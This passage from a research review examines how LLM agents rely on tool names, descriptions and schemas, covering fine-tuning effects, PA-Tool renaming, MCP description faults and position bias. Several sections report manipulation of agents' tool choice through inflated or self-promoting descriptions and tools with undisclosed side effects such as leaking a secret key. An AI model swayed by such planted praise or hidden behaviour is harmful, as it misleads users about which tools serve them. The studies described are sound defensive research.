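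Their own figures don't fit this view very well. The Weather environment has 19 tools and only 311 recorded runs, far fewer runs per tool than SciWorld, yet fine-tuned models made almost no old-name calls there, and three of the four had an IR just below 1. AgentLM failed completely on AgentBench's WebShop, which has two actions and 351 runs. Task length may also matter. The average recorded run has about 20 rounds in SciWorld and 13 in ALFWorld but only 5 in Weather, and a longer task gives an agent more opportunities to use an old name.

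The amount of training also matters, although more is not always worse. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the AgentBench runs and tested it after each pass. On the database tasks, early training raised the model's score with the original names, lowered its score with new ones, and increased IR. Later passes narrowed the gap again. The recovery was weaker on the operating-system tasks, and in a similar experiment on SciWorld the gap lasted through all eight passes. A developer who watches only the score with the original names might stop training on the database tasks when the model is most dependent on those names.

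### Reinforcement learning and three versions of one toolset

Imitation isn't the only way to train an agent on a fixed interface. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks itself and learns from a reward for success. They turned ALFWorld's commands into tool calls and wrote three versions of the toolset. Going to a drawer looks like this in each:

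- Original: `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`
- Renamed: `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`
- Regrouped: `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`

The renamed version keeps the original 13 tools but changes the names of the tools and their parameters. The regrouped version combines the 13 tools into five, and the agent uses an `action` parameter to choose among related operations. The prompt always describes the current version correctly.

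Kim and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the original version with three harnesses. The sparsest gave each tool a one-line description. The middle one added a list of the tools that would work at each step. The richest also explained when each tool applies and how it combines with the others, and tracked what the agent was carrying. They tested each agent with the same harness it had in training.

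Even agents trained with the sparsest harness adapted to the renamed version, but they failed badly with the regrouped version. One 7-billion-parameter model completed 2.7% of the tasks after training, while the same model without this training completed 13.5%. With a second training method, which had worked better on the original tools, 81.2% of the agent's calls were invalid with the sparsest harness and 75.1% with the middle one. With the richest harness, 4.3% were invalid, and the success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%.

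The invalid calls often used names that belonged to neither the old tools nor the new ones. Agents from the sparsest harness wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, but none of the three versions has a tool with either name. An agent from the middle harness wrote `navigate_to("countertop 1")`. In the regrouped toolset, `navigate_to` is a value of the `action` parameter, so this agent had picked up part of the new specification but kept the old pattern of one verb and one object. Agents with the same training could handle a change of names alone, so they had probably learned the structure of a call too firmly.

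Training with detailed descriptions may teach a model to use them. When Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the sparsest harness and gave it the richest one only afterwards, it scored 22.5 points lower on the original tools than a model trained with the richest harness throughout. The success of the richest harness alone doesn't show an effect of training, because those agents also had better descriptions during the test, which would help any model that reads them.

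### Coding agents with only a shell

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found strong tool habits in models they had not trained. They gave four models either a set of dedicated tools, such as `read_file` and `edit_file`, or just `bash`, which lets an agent do the same work by typing commands. In the `bash`-only condition, the prompt required general operations to go through `bash`.

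Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest of three NVIDIA models in the study, often called dedicated tools even when it had only a shell. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after it called tools it didn't have. The average run fell from 71 turns with the full set of tools to 15 with only the shell, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 3. Fan and colleagues attribute the failures to tool-calling patterns the model learned in training.

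When the largest Nemotron-3 model, with 550 billion parameters, had only the shell, its success rate rose from 44.9% to 50.6% on Terminal-Bench and from 65.8% to 69.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It also did more with each command and cost less to run. Mistral-Medium-3.5 improved on Terminal-Bench too but dropped from 68.6% to 45.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, so size is not the only factor.

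The shell-only condition also changed the instructions, the tracking of files and the automatic checks after an edit. Any of these could affect success rates, but they don't explain why a model would call `read_file` when it isn't on the tool list. These are also general models as their developers released them, which is a problem for the view that narrow training creates the habit. If training on particular tools gave the 30B model its habit, that training was part of the developer's own post-training, and no narrow round of fine-tuning was needed.

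Differences between harnesses can also outweigh the effect of training. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on runs from four coding harnesses together. The training improved the model's average solve rate by less than one percentage point, while solve rates on the best and worst harnesses differed by 7.13 points. They found no clear improvement on a fifth harness that was not used in training. The model's performance still depended on the harness after training on several, but the harnesses differ in their feedback and procedures as well as their tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of names.

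### A fine-tuned model that ignores new names

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest counter-evidence in *EO-GYM*. They built an environment with 35 tools for finding, cropping and analysing satellite images, used GPT-4.1 to produce recorded runs, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on 7,642 of them. If the view were right, this kind of trajectory fine-tuning should create the habit, but the model's first-attempt success rate on 1,436 new questions rose from 42% to 65%.

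When Ma and colleagues then renamed every tool the model could see, it scored 66%. The 95% confidence intervals were 63% to 68% for the original names and 64% to 69% for the new ones, which is consistent with a loss of a few points at most. The rate of failed calls stayed at 0.3%, so the model wasn't writing old names and then correcting itself.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the new names differed from the old ones. EO-Gym's tools have long names such as `get_object_bbox_by_optical_image`, so changing one word would leave most of the meaning intact. But PIPE's synonyms are also clear, and fine-tuned models still performed worse with them, so the training may be a better explanation. Ma and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, while Gu and colleagues updated every weight in the model. EO-Gym also offers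 different selections of tools for different kinds of image, between 5 and 15 in the main test, so a single memorised list would be less useful. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but the result rules out the claim that trajectory fine-tuning always makes an agent depend on names.

### Whether fine-tuning damages instruction-following in general

A rival explanation is that heavy fine-tuning makes a model worse at following instructions of any kind. New names would then cause trouble only because they are one more instruction to follow. Gu and colleagues' fine-tuning did do some general harm, since scores fell even with the original names. Qwen3-8B fell from 80 to 16 on Maze and from 88 to 20 on Wordle, and Qwen3-14B fell from 100 to 32 on both. The recorded runs included both games under these names, so a change of interface cannot explain the drops.

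One of the failed runs also looks like general damage. The agent has to use a database table to find how many medals the United States won, but it never queries the table. It answers "Total", the heading of the column it needed, then makes up further questions from the user and answers those in the same way. This failure does not involve reliance on old names.

General damage does not explain why the mistakes so often contain the old names. A generally damaged model would make many kinds of errors, whereas fine-tuned models in SciWorld went from almost no old-name calls to several per task. General damage also does not explain why the models favored the old names when both sets were valid, because using the old names in that test broke no instruction. On WebShop, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its new skill when the names changed, which required it to follow the new instructions.

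The two effects probably work together in the runs with `click` and `go to`. Fine-tuning makes the trained word the model's default, and a loss of general ability would make the model less likely to follow the correction. AgentLM's failure on WebShop could be due more to the loss of general ability, given its IR of 1.00. An experimenter could separate the two effects by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same runs, keeping the names fixed for one copy and varying them for the other. General damage should affect both copies equally. Lin and colleagues' function masking comes closest to this experiment, since the Hammer models handled random names better than xLAM-1B despite also being heavily fine-tuned.

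## The view that familiar names are useful evidence

A programmer who comes across a function named `get_weather` guesses what it does before reading the documentation, and is usually right. On this view, it is mostly sensible for a model to rely on names too, and if a tool's name confuses the model, the developer should rename the tool rather than retrain the model. Function masking instead treats the reliance on names as a fault and trains it away.

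### How reliable real descriptions are

A tool's name is quick to read because it is only a few tokens (word fragments) long. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent gets to the user's request.

Many descriptions are not reliable enough to justify the tokens they use. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and found that 11.3% had no description. MCP's Python toolkit can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, so a developer who leaves out the comment may unknowingly publish a tool without a description. An agent can then judge the tool only by its name and parameters.

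Shi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the other 17,030 tool definitions with the code behind them. They asked it once whether the two matched and once whether they conflicted, and used another prompt to settle disagreements. It flagged 11.2% of the tools as mismatched. When the researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand, they found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases. The true rate is probably a little higher, at about 13% if those error rates hold for the whole collection, but five missed cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

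One flagged tool is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its function, `query_exchange_rates`, looks up exchange rates. If the server lists the tool under its function's name, an agent that relies on the name instead of the description will correctly identify what the tool does. According to another description, the user has to approve each order before it goes to a trading exchange, but the function, `submit_order`, submits the order immediately. Overstatement was the most common fault, found in 35% of the flagged tools, and a two-word name is too short to overstate much.

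A tool's name has little room for warnings. One tool that supposedly just repeats a message also returns a secret key from the server, which an agent couldn't have guessed from the name or the description. Undisclosed side effects accounted for a quarter of the flagged cases.

Shi and colleagues judged the name, description and schema together, so their figures don't show how often the name itself is wrong. The case for trusting names depends heavily on that rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of descriptions and 2% of names are wrong, independently of each other. Then exactly one of the two is wrong for 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6% of tools, and the name is the accurate one in 84% of those cases. If names were wrong as often as descriptions, the name would be the accurate one in half of those cases.

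Wrong names may be less common than wrong descriptions, since a function needs a name before it can run but doesn't need a description. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs that developers write the code first and the description last. In a collection of 10,831 MCP servers, they counted 3,449 cases in which a description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns, faults that a tool's name can't make up for.

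Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, applied a stricter standard. Three models scored the descriptions of 856 tools on six qualities, and 97.1% fell short on at least one. A description could fail just by lacking examples, so that figure overstates the problem. It is more worrying that 56% didn't make the tool's purpose clear. One of these tools was `airbnb_search`, whose name alone gives a fair idea of what it does.

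Hasan and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite a set of tool descriptions. Agents' success rate on realistic tasks rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, which would not have happened if the models had ignored descriptions. But with the longer descriptions, agents also took a median of 67% more steps, and performance fell in about one case in six.

One drawback of familiar names is that many developers choose the same ones, so the names don't help an agent decide between servers. Wang and colleagues counted 7,894 cases of repeated tool names and attributed these to generic choices such as `read_file` and `get_data`.

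### What AI companies advise

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents*, a guide from September 2025, recommends starting a tool's name with the name of its service, such as `asana_search` and `jira_search` for two work-tracking services. It also recommends unambiguous parameter names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. Anthropic found that whether the service's name came at the start or the end of a tool's name had "non-trivial effects" on its test results. The guide gives no figures for these effects. They varied by model, so Anthropic tells developers to run their own tests.

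Anthropic reports a clearer benefit from changing the labels in the data that tools return. Claude retrieved information more precisely when readable names replaced long random identifiers, and even numbering the items from zero helped. Those numbers have no more meaning than the random identifiers, so part of the benefit probably comes from the labels being easier to copy.

The guide doesn't treat descriptions as less important than names. When Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, Anthropic fixed this by improving the search tool's description. OpenAI's advice to keep a terminal command's name when a dedicated tool replaces it is closer to fitting the tool to the model.

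### How PA-Tool chooses a name

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* takes that idea further by letting the model name its own tools. The method, PA-Tool, dates from October 2025 and is meant for small models, which often call a plausible tool that isn't on the list. It borrows a technique for detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. When a model has seen a piece of text often, its answers tend to be nearly identical each time, a property known as peakedness. PA-Tool uses peakedness to find names the model already knows:

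1. It gives the model the description of a tool or parameter and samples 32 possible names.
2. For each sample, it counts how many of the others are nearly the same.
3. It keeps the name with the highest count. If there is a tie, it keeps the one closest to the name the model produces with no randomness in its sampling.
4. It puts the new name in the tool definition and translates the model's calls back to the real name.

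The count in the second step is the peakedness score. For a sample *s*ᵢ,

φ(*s*ᵢ) = the number of other samples *s*ⱼ for which *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × *L*.

Here *d* is the edit distance, the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other, and *L* is the length of the longest sample.

Suppose a developer has named the current-weather tool `Skylark`, after a product. The model reads the description and suggests ten names. The counts are invented, and the example uses ten samples rather than 32 to keep it short.

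| Suggested name | Times suggested | Peakedness |
|---|---|---|
| `weather_report` | 4 | 3 |
| `get_weather` | 3 | 4 |
| `getWeather` | 1 | 3 |
| `fetch_weather` | 1 | 3 |
| `current_weather` | 1 | 0 |

The longest name has 15 characters, so names count as similar if they are at most three edits apart. Each copy of `get_weather` has four neighbours, which are the two other copies, `getWeather` (two edits away) and `fetch_weather` (three edits away). `weather_report` came up more often, but each copy has only the three other copies as neighbours. PA-Tool therefore renames the tool to `get_weather`, and when the model calls `get_weather(city="Lyon, France")`, the call goes to `Skylark`.

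If two tools get the same name, the one with the higher peakedness keeps it and the other gets its next-best name. Renaming all of RoTBench's tools took at most 16 seconds with any of the four main models.

To check that peakedness reflects familiarity, the researchers trained these models repeatedly on a set of tool definitions. Peakedness rose by up to 25.8%, so exposure increases it. But a model can also give the same name every time because a plain description makes that name obvious, so a high score doesn't prove that the model saw the name in training.

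Familiarity can also come from publicity. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on text full of references to one provider's tool made a model favour that provider over others whose tools did the same job. Familiarity of this kind is not evidence that the tool is the better choice.

### What renaming gained

The main tests used the RoTBench and MetaTool benchmarks. MetaTool has 199 tools, and the model chooses from a short list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after renaming.

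| Model | MetaTool: similar tools | MetaTool: no suitable tool | MetaTool: several tools needed | RoTBench: choice of tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.7 → 50.0 | 83.6 → 86.2 | 75.1 → 72.6 | 12.4 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 → 64.1 | 78.3 → 88.2 | 78.3 → 84.9 | 49.5 → 55.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 55.0 → 65.7 | 43.6 → 60.6 | 79.1 → 80.5 | 56.2 → 62.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61.5 → 70.4 | 53.5 → 66.0 | 78.7 → 88.3 | 58.1 → 68.6 |

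The largest gain, 17 points, was on tasks where the right answer was that no tool was suitable. Among Llama3.1-8B's mistakes on MetaTool, calls to plausible but non-existent tools fell by 80%, mix-ups between similar tools by 24%, and choices of an unrelated tool by 19%.

The benefit was smaller in longer tasks. On τ-Bench, where an agent deals with a simulated shop customer, Llama3.1-8B's calls to non-existent tools fell only from 115 to 98, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

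Renaming didn't always help. On tasks that needed several tools, Qwen2.5-3B did slightly worse, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite lost 4 to 6 points, and GPT-4.1-mini gained 12. Llama3.3-70B's scores changed little on most tests. On average, the larger models gained less. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from familiarity. MetaTool has some obscure names, such as `Figlet` for a tool that turns text into pictures made of characters. PA-Tool changed it to `ascii_converter`, which is clearer to anyone. Three people with software experience compared the old and new names without knowing which was which. They preferred the new name about half the time and the old one about a tenth of the time.

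For Llama3.1-8B, names written by two human annotators scored within 3 points of PA-Tool's names on every MetaTool task. The names the model suggested most often, chosen without calculating peakedness, also scored within 3 points. Clear names would explain most of that model's gain. They would explain less of Llama3.2-3B's gain, because PA-Tool's names beat the human ones by 5 to 8 points on that model.

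Comparing PA-Tool with a different fix helps clarify the effect of the new names. Software can restrict a model's output to tool names on the list. On RoTBench, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% under PA-Tool. When the two methods were combined, three of the four models chose the right tool slightly less often than with the restriction alone, while Llama3.2-3B gained 6 points.

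With the same restriction on MetaTool, the new names raised scores by up to 4 points when the tools were similar, but lowered them by up to 2.4 points on tasks tailored to particular kinds of user. Much of the benefit of familiar names therefore seems to come from the model writing a valid name, and less from it understanding the tools better. However, the restriction can push a model to name a tool when none is suitable. On tasks with no suitable tool, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%.

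### When a tool stops doing what its name suggests

PA-Tool generates names from descriptions alone, so it copies any mistakes in them. If it renamed the exchange-rate tool that has the weather description, it would probably choose a familiar weather name and remove the only accurate clue, the original name. It works best for a developer who can check the descriptions first. It is less suited to unreliable third-party servers, even though their poor descriptions are a large part of the case for trusting names.

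A broader objection is that a tool fitted to what the model expects from its name works only as long as it does what the name usually means. Suppose a developer changes `get_weather` to return yesterday's readings because they cost less. A model that relies on the name may report yesterday's rain as today's, and a more familiar name gives it less reason to check. The benchmark results don't measure this risk, because no test changed what a tool with a familiar name did.

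A defender of this view can answer that the developer should have chosen another name, such as `get_yesterdays_weather`. With PA-Tool, that would mean updating the description and doing a new run, which takes a few seconds. This is a good answer when one developer controls both the name and the behaviour, but renaming is harder when other programs already depend on the old name.

It also doesn't help with differences too small to put in a name. The `send_email` tools that Li and colleagues counted took dozens of different sets of parameters, and developers could hardly invent a clear name for each. An agent still has to read the schema to call the one it has been given.

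## How much names weigh when agents choose between tools

Li and colleagues searched the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools from five public registries and, after removing duplicates, found 288 that send email, including 169 named `send_email`. Only 14.8% of those 169 used the most common set of parameters (`to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc` and `bcc`), and about two thirds had only a brief description. An agent choosing between tools with the same name has to rely on something other than the name.

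Several experiments have changed one part of a tool definition at a time to see how it affects which tool an agent chooses. In some, every tool can do the job, so no choice is wrong and the results show only what influences the choice between suitable tools. In others, only one tool can do it, and a wrong choice means that something else influenced the agent more than what the specification says the tools do. When the tools are equivalent, a large effect of names doesn't show that agents ignore specifications, because a name is a reasonable way to break a tie, and a small effect doesn't show that agents would resist a misleading name.

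### Five tasks and five models

Li and colleagues studied equivalent tools. They chose five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, creating an issue (a problem report on the code-hosting site GitHub) and creating a pull request (a proposed change to code). For each task they wrote 50 requests and gave each model two, three or five tools that differed in one part of the definition. These were the two versions of each part for email:

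| Part | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` | `message-server` |
| Tool name | `send_email` | `send_gmail` |
| Description | Also explains the parameters and the result | "Send a new email." |
| Parameters | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` |

Version A is the more common form in the registries, except for descriptions, where it is the fuller one. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Li and colleagues switched thinking off, or set it to minimal for Gemini, so the results apply to quick choices.

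Models also tend to prefer tools in certain places on a list. To separate this from the effect of the wording, Li and colleagues rotated the lists and fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyse choices from a set of options. It gives each tool a score with two parts, β if the tool has version A and γ for its place on the list. The probability of choosing tool *i* is then

P(*i*) = exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ),

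where *x*ᵢ is 1 for version A and 0 for version B, and γ is 0 for the last place. The fitting procedure finds the values of β and γ that make the observed choices most likely. The rest of the definition is the same for every tool on the list, so it cancels out.

Version A multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen over a version B tool by e^β, wherever the two appear on the list, so a β of zero means that the change made no difference. When GPT-5.4 mini chose among three email tools, β was 1.98 for the tool name and 4.13 for the parameters. The common name multiplied the odds by about 7, and the common parameters by about 62.

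Tool names affected GPT-5.4 mini's choices most in the email task. The next table covers all the tasks with three tools on the list. Li and colleagues worded the pull-request task in two ways, and counting each wording separately gives 30 combinations of task and model. An effect counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Part changed | Clear effects | Direction |
|---|---|---|
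| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 towards the common form, 2 away from it |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | All towards the common form |
| Description | 21 of 30 | All towards the fuller one |
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 22 towards the common form, 1 away from it |

Some totals are below 30 because the formula gives no finite estimate when a model always chooses the same way. That happened twice with schemas, where the model chose the common form every time.

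Tool names had the least consistent influence in Li and colleagues' tests, but they compared only clear names, such as `get_weather` with `weather_current` and `create_pull_request` with `create_pr`. They did not test misleading names. Which of two clear names a tool had evidently made little difference to the models' choices. This is compatible with the large effect Qi and colleagues found when they gave a tool an obscure name such as `msg_dispatch`.

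Some of the schema changes were also much bigger than the name changes. In the issue task, version B replaced four parameters with a single `params_dict`, and neither the schema nor the brief description listed the fields it should contain. All five models chose the tool with separate parameters in at least 93% of trials. An agent that read the specification carefully would make the same choice, because it would have to guess how to call the other tool.

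The pull-request task gives better evidence that models compare the schema with the request, because their preference between two schemas changed with the request's phrasing. One schema had separate `owner` and `repo` parameters, while the other had a single `repository` parameter. When the request gave the owner and repository separately, all five models favoured the separate parameters. When it gave them as one path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`, that preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the single parameter.

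### A parameter name that puts models off

Li and colleagues then offered models two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient parameter. The models chose the tool with `recipient_id` over the one with `to` in 1% to 10% of trials, but chose the tool with `receiver` over the one with `to` in 35% to 51%, close to an even split. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models were not just matching words. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` implies an account identifier, while the user had supplied an email address.

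The study counts this as a schema effect because parameter names are part of the schema, but it is also a name effect. Both parameters took a string, neither had a description, and both tools were described as "Send a new email." Only the parameter's name suggested what kind of string to supply. So although tool names had little influence in this study, the name prior for a single parameter nearly removed a tool from consideration.

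The effect almost disappeared when Li and colleagues gave the two recipient parameters the same description. The models had chosen the tool with `to` in 90% to 99% of trials, and this fell to 50% to 60%. The name had influenced the choice only while the specification was incomplete. This is good evidence against the claim that models go by names whatever the description says, at least for parameters with complete descriptions.

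### What happens when the descriptions change

Blankenstein and colleagues made more drastic changes. They collected ten groups of five tools from a public marketplace, with every tool in a group doing the same job, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They scrambled names or descriptions, or moved them between tools, and measured how much the models' choices shifted. The models reasoned briefly before choosing.

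The measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in each tool's share of choices. Suppose a model chooses three tools 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, and after a change, 20%, 60% and 20%. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices have moved to another tool.

Scrambling all the descriptions, including those of parameters, moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices by an average distance of 0.45. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description moved them by 0.42, and swapping that description with the least popular tool's moved them by 0.34. The results varied a lot between groups, so the ranking of these three changes is uncertain. Changing names alone moved choices less, and less predictably. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern.

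One of the name changes shuffled the names among the five tools in a group. All five did the same job, so a weather tool given another weather tool's name still had a broadly accurate name. The test can therefore show whether a model favors a particular name, but not whether a wrong name would outweigh a correct description.

Descriptions didn't fully explain the agents' choices either. Swapping two descriptions reversed the tools' popularity in one group but changed almost nothing in another. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled both names and descriptions, Gemini's choices became more uneven, even though almost no readable text distinguished the tools. Training on text about one provider's tool accounts for only part of such preferences. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% of an even split.

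Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave each model two copies of the same tool, with names that differed only in a final 1 or 2, and tested each pair in both orders. They added a sentence to one copy's description that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and recommended using it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then made correct calls to the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and to the original in 10.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did so in 66.9% and 8.5% of cases. When the edited description combined several such additions, each model made more than 11 times as many correct calls to that copy as to the original.

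The added sentence worked on all ten models in the study, including a later version of Hammer, which Lin and colleagues had trained with hidden names to make it rely on descriptions. That training evidently doesn't teach a model to discount empty claims. The most susceptible model was o4-mini, which on average used tools with the added sentence about 17 times as often as their competitors. Since o4-mini is a reasoning model, thinking before a choice may not help.

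*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separated praise from information, using a script to check that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool could do. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as one superlative phrase.

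Useful content in a tool's description also affects whether agents choose it. When Wang and colleagues varied the descriptions of ten types of MCP server, explaining what a server does raised its selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy added 8.8 percentage points and conciseness added 1.5.

Apart from Li and colleagues' small effects for tool names, these results seem to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that changing a tool's name does three times as much harm as changing its description. But the tests measured different things. Qi and colleagues' errors included calls to a remembered name that was no longer on the list, while in Li and colleagues' study, failed requests and trials without a call to a listed tool made up at most 1.3% of any set. A model can have a strong habit of writing a remembered name and still give names little weight when it compares the listed tools.

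### The order of the list

When tools are nearly the same, their order can affect an agent's choice more than anything written about them. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two functionally identical tools, and it correctly called the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, when two tools differed only in server name or only in tool name, all five models chose the first in at least 92% of trials.

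Agents don't always prefer the tool listed first. Wang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, the same model always chose the first when the tools differed only in names or descriptions. The direction of the preference must therefore depend on the set-up as well as the model.

Longer lists may make the problem worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from up to 160 options, and their choices shifted further towards the front as the list grew. Numbering the options in reverse didn't remove the effect, so the models weren't simply drawn to low numbers. The options were not tools, but an agent connected to many servers can have a similarly long list of tools.

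Experiments on tool names have to allow for agents' preference for certain positions in the list. If a researcher always puts the renamed tool second, a preference for the first position will look like an effect of the name. Rotating the order prevents that mistake, but a strong order preference can still make a weak effect of the name hard to detect. Li and colleagues found few clear effects with two tools on the list because the models so often chose by position. Some of the models' apparent indifference to tool names may have the same cause.

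Listing order matters much less when the tools differ in a way that bears on the request. In Wang's study, GPT-5.4-nano chose the first of two identically described tools 72 points more often than the second, but the gap was zero when a stated region or language ruled one tool out. Li and colleagues saw a similar change when they added an optional `cc` parameter to one of two email tools. The five models took the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials when the user didn't ask to copy anyone in, but when the user did, they all chose the tool with `cc` in every valid trial, even if it was listed second.

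### When only one tool can do the job

The tools are otherwise equivalent, but only the one with `cc` can fulfil the request for a copied recipient. Li and colleagues used this request to test the parameter name `recipient_id` again, giving that name to the tool with `cc` and leaving the other tool with `to`. Gemini and Qwen still chose the tool with `cc` in every valid trial. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53% to 67% of valid trials, and otherwise called a tool that could not copy anyone.

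In those trials, the agent gave more weight to a name than to a capability in the schema that the request plainly needed. The choice had some basis, because neither parameter had a description and a tool that really needed an identifier would have rejected an email address. But the agent would have sent the email without the requested copy.

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested a wider range of mistakes. A canary tool is an extra tool that looks suitable but has a particular fault, so a call to it suggests what kind of mistake the agent made. The researchers built 12 ordinary tools, six kinds of canary and 120 tasks. Eight models did every task three times without canaries, three times with kinds chosen for that task, and three times with all six kinds, for a total of 8,640 runs.

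The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a model called a canary of each kind at least once, when the researchers chose the kinds for the task. The hosted models, which run on their providers' servers, are Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Probe | Fault in the added tool | Hosted models, average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
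| Inflated description | Claims power that the task doesn't need | 21.6 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Hidden prerequisite | Needs a login that its description omits | 9.4 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| Too narrow | Covers one fixed case, such as a single city | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Name-matching | Returns stored data, as its description states | 2.1 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| Out of date | Carries an old date or version | 0.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
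| Impossible input | Requires a key that the agent doesn't have | 0.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

Anand and Chattaraj designed the name-matching probe to test whether a model reads descriptions or goes by names. The hosted models' 2.1% failure rate isn't strong evidence that they read descriptions, because the canary's name only paraphrases the real tool's name and doesn't contradict the description. In one task, the list had `web_search` and a canary named `find_online`. GPT-4.1 needed the latest dollar-yen exchange rate and called `find_online` despite the warning about stored data. An agent that simply chose the more familiar name would have called `web_search` and passed. The probe can therefore be used to detect agents that overlook a warning, but passing it doesn't show that an agent read the descriptions carefully.

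### Whether strong models believe descriptions too readily

The hosted models failed the inflated-description probe ten times as often as the name-matching probe. That suggests a new weakness in strong models, which read the descriptions but trust them too much. But the first probe changes the name as well as the description. The agent sees `advanced_convert_units` beside `convert_units`, so both the name and the description make the tool sound more capable. The canary's description also didn't rule it out for converting miles to kilometres, so an agent that chose it misjudged what the task needed but didn't go against the specification.

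Anand and Chattaraj also ran the tasks with milder tool descriptions but kept the names the same. GPT-4.1's rate of calls to the inflated tool fell only from 57.9% to 49.2%. The word "advanced" in the name may explain some of the remaining calls, although the milder description still promised extra precision. GPT-4.1's high rate raises the average for the hosted models, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever called these tools.

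Wang's study has a cleaner test, because the names play no part and the praised tool's description shows that it can't do the job. When the limit was a region or a language, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini never chose the praised tool, but in an earlier, exploratory round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials. When the limit was a number, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of wrong choices from 16% to 51% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0% to 21%.

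GPT-5.4-nano seems to have had trouble when the numbers were awkward to compare. With a 300-megabyte file and limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, it chose the wrong tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. With 120 people to email and a limit of 3 recipients, it made no mistakes without praise and chose wrongly in 20% of trials with it. When Wang removed the praise and put the limits in separate labelled fields, the model's share of correct choices across the numeric tasks rose from 49% to 88%. Small models can act on a plain fact in a description, but praise may sway them when the fact takes some working out. There is less evidence that this happens with the strongest models.

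Reading a description carefully doesn't help when the description is wrong. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists faults that developers have reported in real software. In one, a misleading description of a filter led a tool to return every record instead of the selected ones. In another, a parameter's description gave "1h ago" as the default. Agents followed the description and sent that value, but their calls failed because the program couldn't read times in that form.

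### Name, description and schema together

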